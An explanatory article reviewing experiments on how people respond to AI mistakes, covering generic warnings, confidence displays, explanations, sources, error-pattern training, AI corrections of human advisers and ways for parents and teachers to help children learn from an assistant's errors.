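Most AI products carry a warning that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three patients whose symptoms fitted two illnesses equally well, then read advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the other illness. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The result is imprecise, and because students rarely followed the advice even without the warning, the warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much.

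Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help the user choose which ones to check. In Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment, instructions to stay cautious didn't improve people's results.

Correcting a specific falsehood seems to work better than warning people about AI in general. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared correcting a misleading article after people had read it with showing them a message beforehand that was designed to lower their trust in AI-generated information. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the message made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the article's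 influence. The correction did reduce it (Scimex, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*).

### Less reliance on right and wrong answers alike

An aid that makes people reject more wrong answers from an AI may also make them reject more right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right. Some people saw the advice alone, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or with an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

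The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Highlighting and implied answers lowered reliance on both, although the drops in reliance on right advice were not statistically significant on their own. When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, no version of the advice, including the reminder, made them better at telling good advice from bad. In that task, hiding the final figure cut the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%.

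The value of such a trade depends on how accurate the assistant is. When right and wrong advice were equally common, highlighting raised the share of correct decisions about whether to follow the advice from 55% to 57%. If the advice had been right in nine out of ten disagreements and people had behaved the same way, highlighting would have lowered that share from 64% to 53%. An aid that looks useful in an experiment with many planted errors could therefore do harm when the assistant is usually right.

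### Confidence in words and figures

An accurate confidence display would be more useful than a general warning because it would show users which answers to check. Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time on half its answers and 81% on the other half, or 90% overall. If a check takes one minute and an unchecked error wastes 15, a user who can't tell the halves apart should check everything, which takes one minute per answer. A user who can tell them apart should check only the weaker half, which reduces the average time spent on checks and errors to about 0.58 minutes per answer.

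Confidence displays have had small effects when tested. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers showed confidence as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62.

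Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence display, trust fell by 1.4 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. A large fall is understandable, since this was the only answer they had seen from the chatbot. The type of display no longer made a significant difference to trust, but trust fell more after confident mistakes than after hesitant ones.

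That penalty makes sense. When an accurate confidence display shows 85%, the answer is wrong 15% of the time. With a useless display, the answer is wrong half the time, whatever figure it shows. A mistake at 85% is therefore 3.3 times as likely with the useless display. When an accurate display shows 30%, the answer is wrong 70% of the time, so a mistake at that figure is slight evidence that the display is accurate.

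A confidence display helps only if people know what it means. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, which would be a reason to skip the checks the display was supposed to prompt. Practice may solve this. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned over repeated trials to interpret an AI's confidence, even when the researchers had reversed it so that high confidence went with wrong answers.

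Hedging in words seems less helpful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation seems to help people catch an AI's mistake only if they can follow it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested people on visual pattern puzzles or verbal logic questions, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. On the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer corrected 28% of its wrong answers and accepted 63% of its right ones. Adding the AI's explanation raised these rates to 48% and 89%. Showing the AI's probability for each option raised corrections only to 35% and lowered acceptance of right answers to 55%.

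On the visual puzzles, the order was reversed. People who saw probabilities corrected 38% of wrong answers, and those who saw explanations corrected 16%. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant. It may be harder to compare a written account of a visual pattern with the picture than to look for a gap in a written argument about a logic question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

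A source helps by making an answer quicker to check. If a link to the right passage cuts a check from a minute to 12 seconds, and an unchecked error wastes 15 minutes, checking is worthwhile at any trust below 0.987. The user who trusts an assistant at 0.95 should then check even before seeing a mistake. This works only if the link is genuine and the user opens it. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed an AI's links to websites that didn't exist, and another admitted they probably wouldn't check a source when in a rush.

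### Accuracy figures, feedback and practice

An overall accuracy figure doesn't guarantee that people will use an assistant well. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles and learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37% right on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answers. Anyone who believed the 76% figure and knew how often they were wrong on their own should have accepted nearly every answer the AI gave.

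Figures for each kind of task should help more, because they show where to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and others in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three fields. A neutral "black box" presentation also seemed to help people notice where an AI was strong or weak.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried teaching such patterns directly. Twenty people said whether they would use GPT-3.5, a now outdated AI, for each of 20 exam questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures, and the average improvement was large. But every participant took the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

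The lesson also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched questions to descriptions that didn't fit. A user who generalises from a mistake they have seen runs the same risk. Such lessons also go out of date. In a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five kinds that GPT-3.5 got wrong at least a third of the time, but only one kind that the newer GPT-4o got wrong that often.

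A user can know that an assistant is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. An earlier attempt to teach people GPT-3.5's weaknesses did not improve the answers they gave with its help, which may be why it looked like a failure. A user who can't answer the question alone needs another source as well as a warning.

Training didn't fully protect doctors from an AI's errors. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given a version with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than the others. All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

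The evidence for quick feedback is stronger, because participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues adjusted to an adviser's reliability only when they saw the right answers. Everyday users seldom get feedback unless they arrange it. They can do this by checking a few of the assistant's answers in each subject they use it for, chosen at random so that they don't check only the ones that seemed suspicious.

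### When an AI corrects an expert

The person who sees a mistake may be relying on a human expert who uses AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. For about half of them, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. The adviser then discovered the problem by consulting a rule book, by asking an AI assistant to check, or through an automatic alert from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

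Trust in the adviser fell after a mistake even though the final schedule was right. Without AI, people rated the adviser 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was. When the adviser called on the AI, the ratings were 83 and 67. Willingness to use the adviser again fell by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale without AI, 1.2 when the adviser asked the AI and 0.6 when the AI stepped in automatically. The smaller falls with AI suggest that it limited the damage, but the differences between the falls were not statistically significant. Catching the mistake did not significantly increase trust in the AI.

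It was reasonable to trust the adviser less, because the mistake was evidence about the adviser no matter who corrected it. It may also be reasonable not to give the AI credit for the correction. People probably expect a scheduling program to recognise an invalid course, so seeing it do so once tells them little.

Trust in the checked schedule should fall less than trust in the adviser. Suppose the mistake raises a student's estimate of how often the adviser overlooks an invalid course from 5% to 15%, and the AI catches nine in ten of those. The estimated chance of an invalid final schedule then rises only from 0.5% to 1.5%. Two of the three ratings of the adviser and AI as a team fell significantly, but by less than the ratings of the adviser alone. If people react to lawyers in the same way, a program that catches false citations will make a firm's filings safer, but a lawyer whose false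 citation it catches in front of a client will still lose some of the client's trust.

### What parents and teachers can do

The best-tested way to help a child who has seen an AI make a mistake is to make sure they find out the right answer. With that feedback, most children in the sticker and word games soon stopped following an informant who kept making mistakes. An adult needn't ask the assistant to apologise, since apologies made no difference in the sticker game.

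Adults can also let children investigate the mistake. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* describes how children aged six to twelve responded when an AI failed at the grid puzzles used by Dangol and colleagues. The children asked the AI to explain its answer and found that the explanation often didn't match the grid it produced. They then gave it hints, checked whether the next attempt was better, and made their instructions more precise.

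A parent or teacher can follow the same steps with any task whose answer the child can judge. The developers noticed that children asked sharper questions and moved from thinking AI could do anything towards noticing its mistakes. But they report no comparison group and no later test of whether the children checked an assistant's answers more carefully. They also chose puzzles that were difficult for AI, so a child who had seen only these might expect an assistant to be wrong about spelling or history far more often than it is.

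It is probably a bad idea to hide an assistant's mistakes from children, because the research that used claims about aliens suggests that noticing false statements may teach children to check claims.
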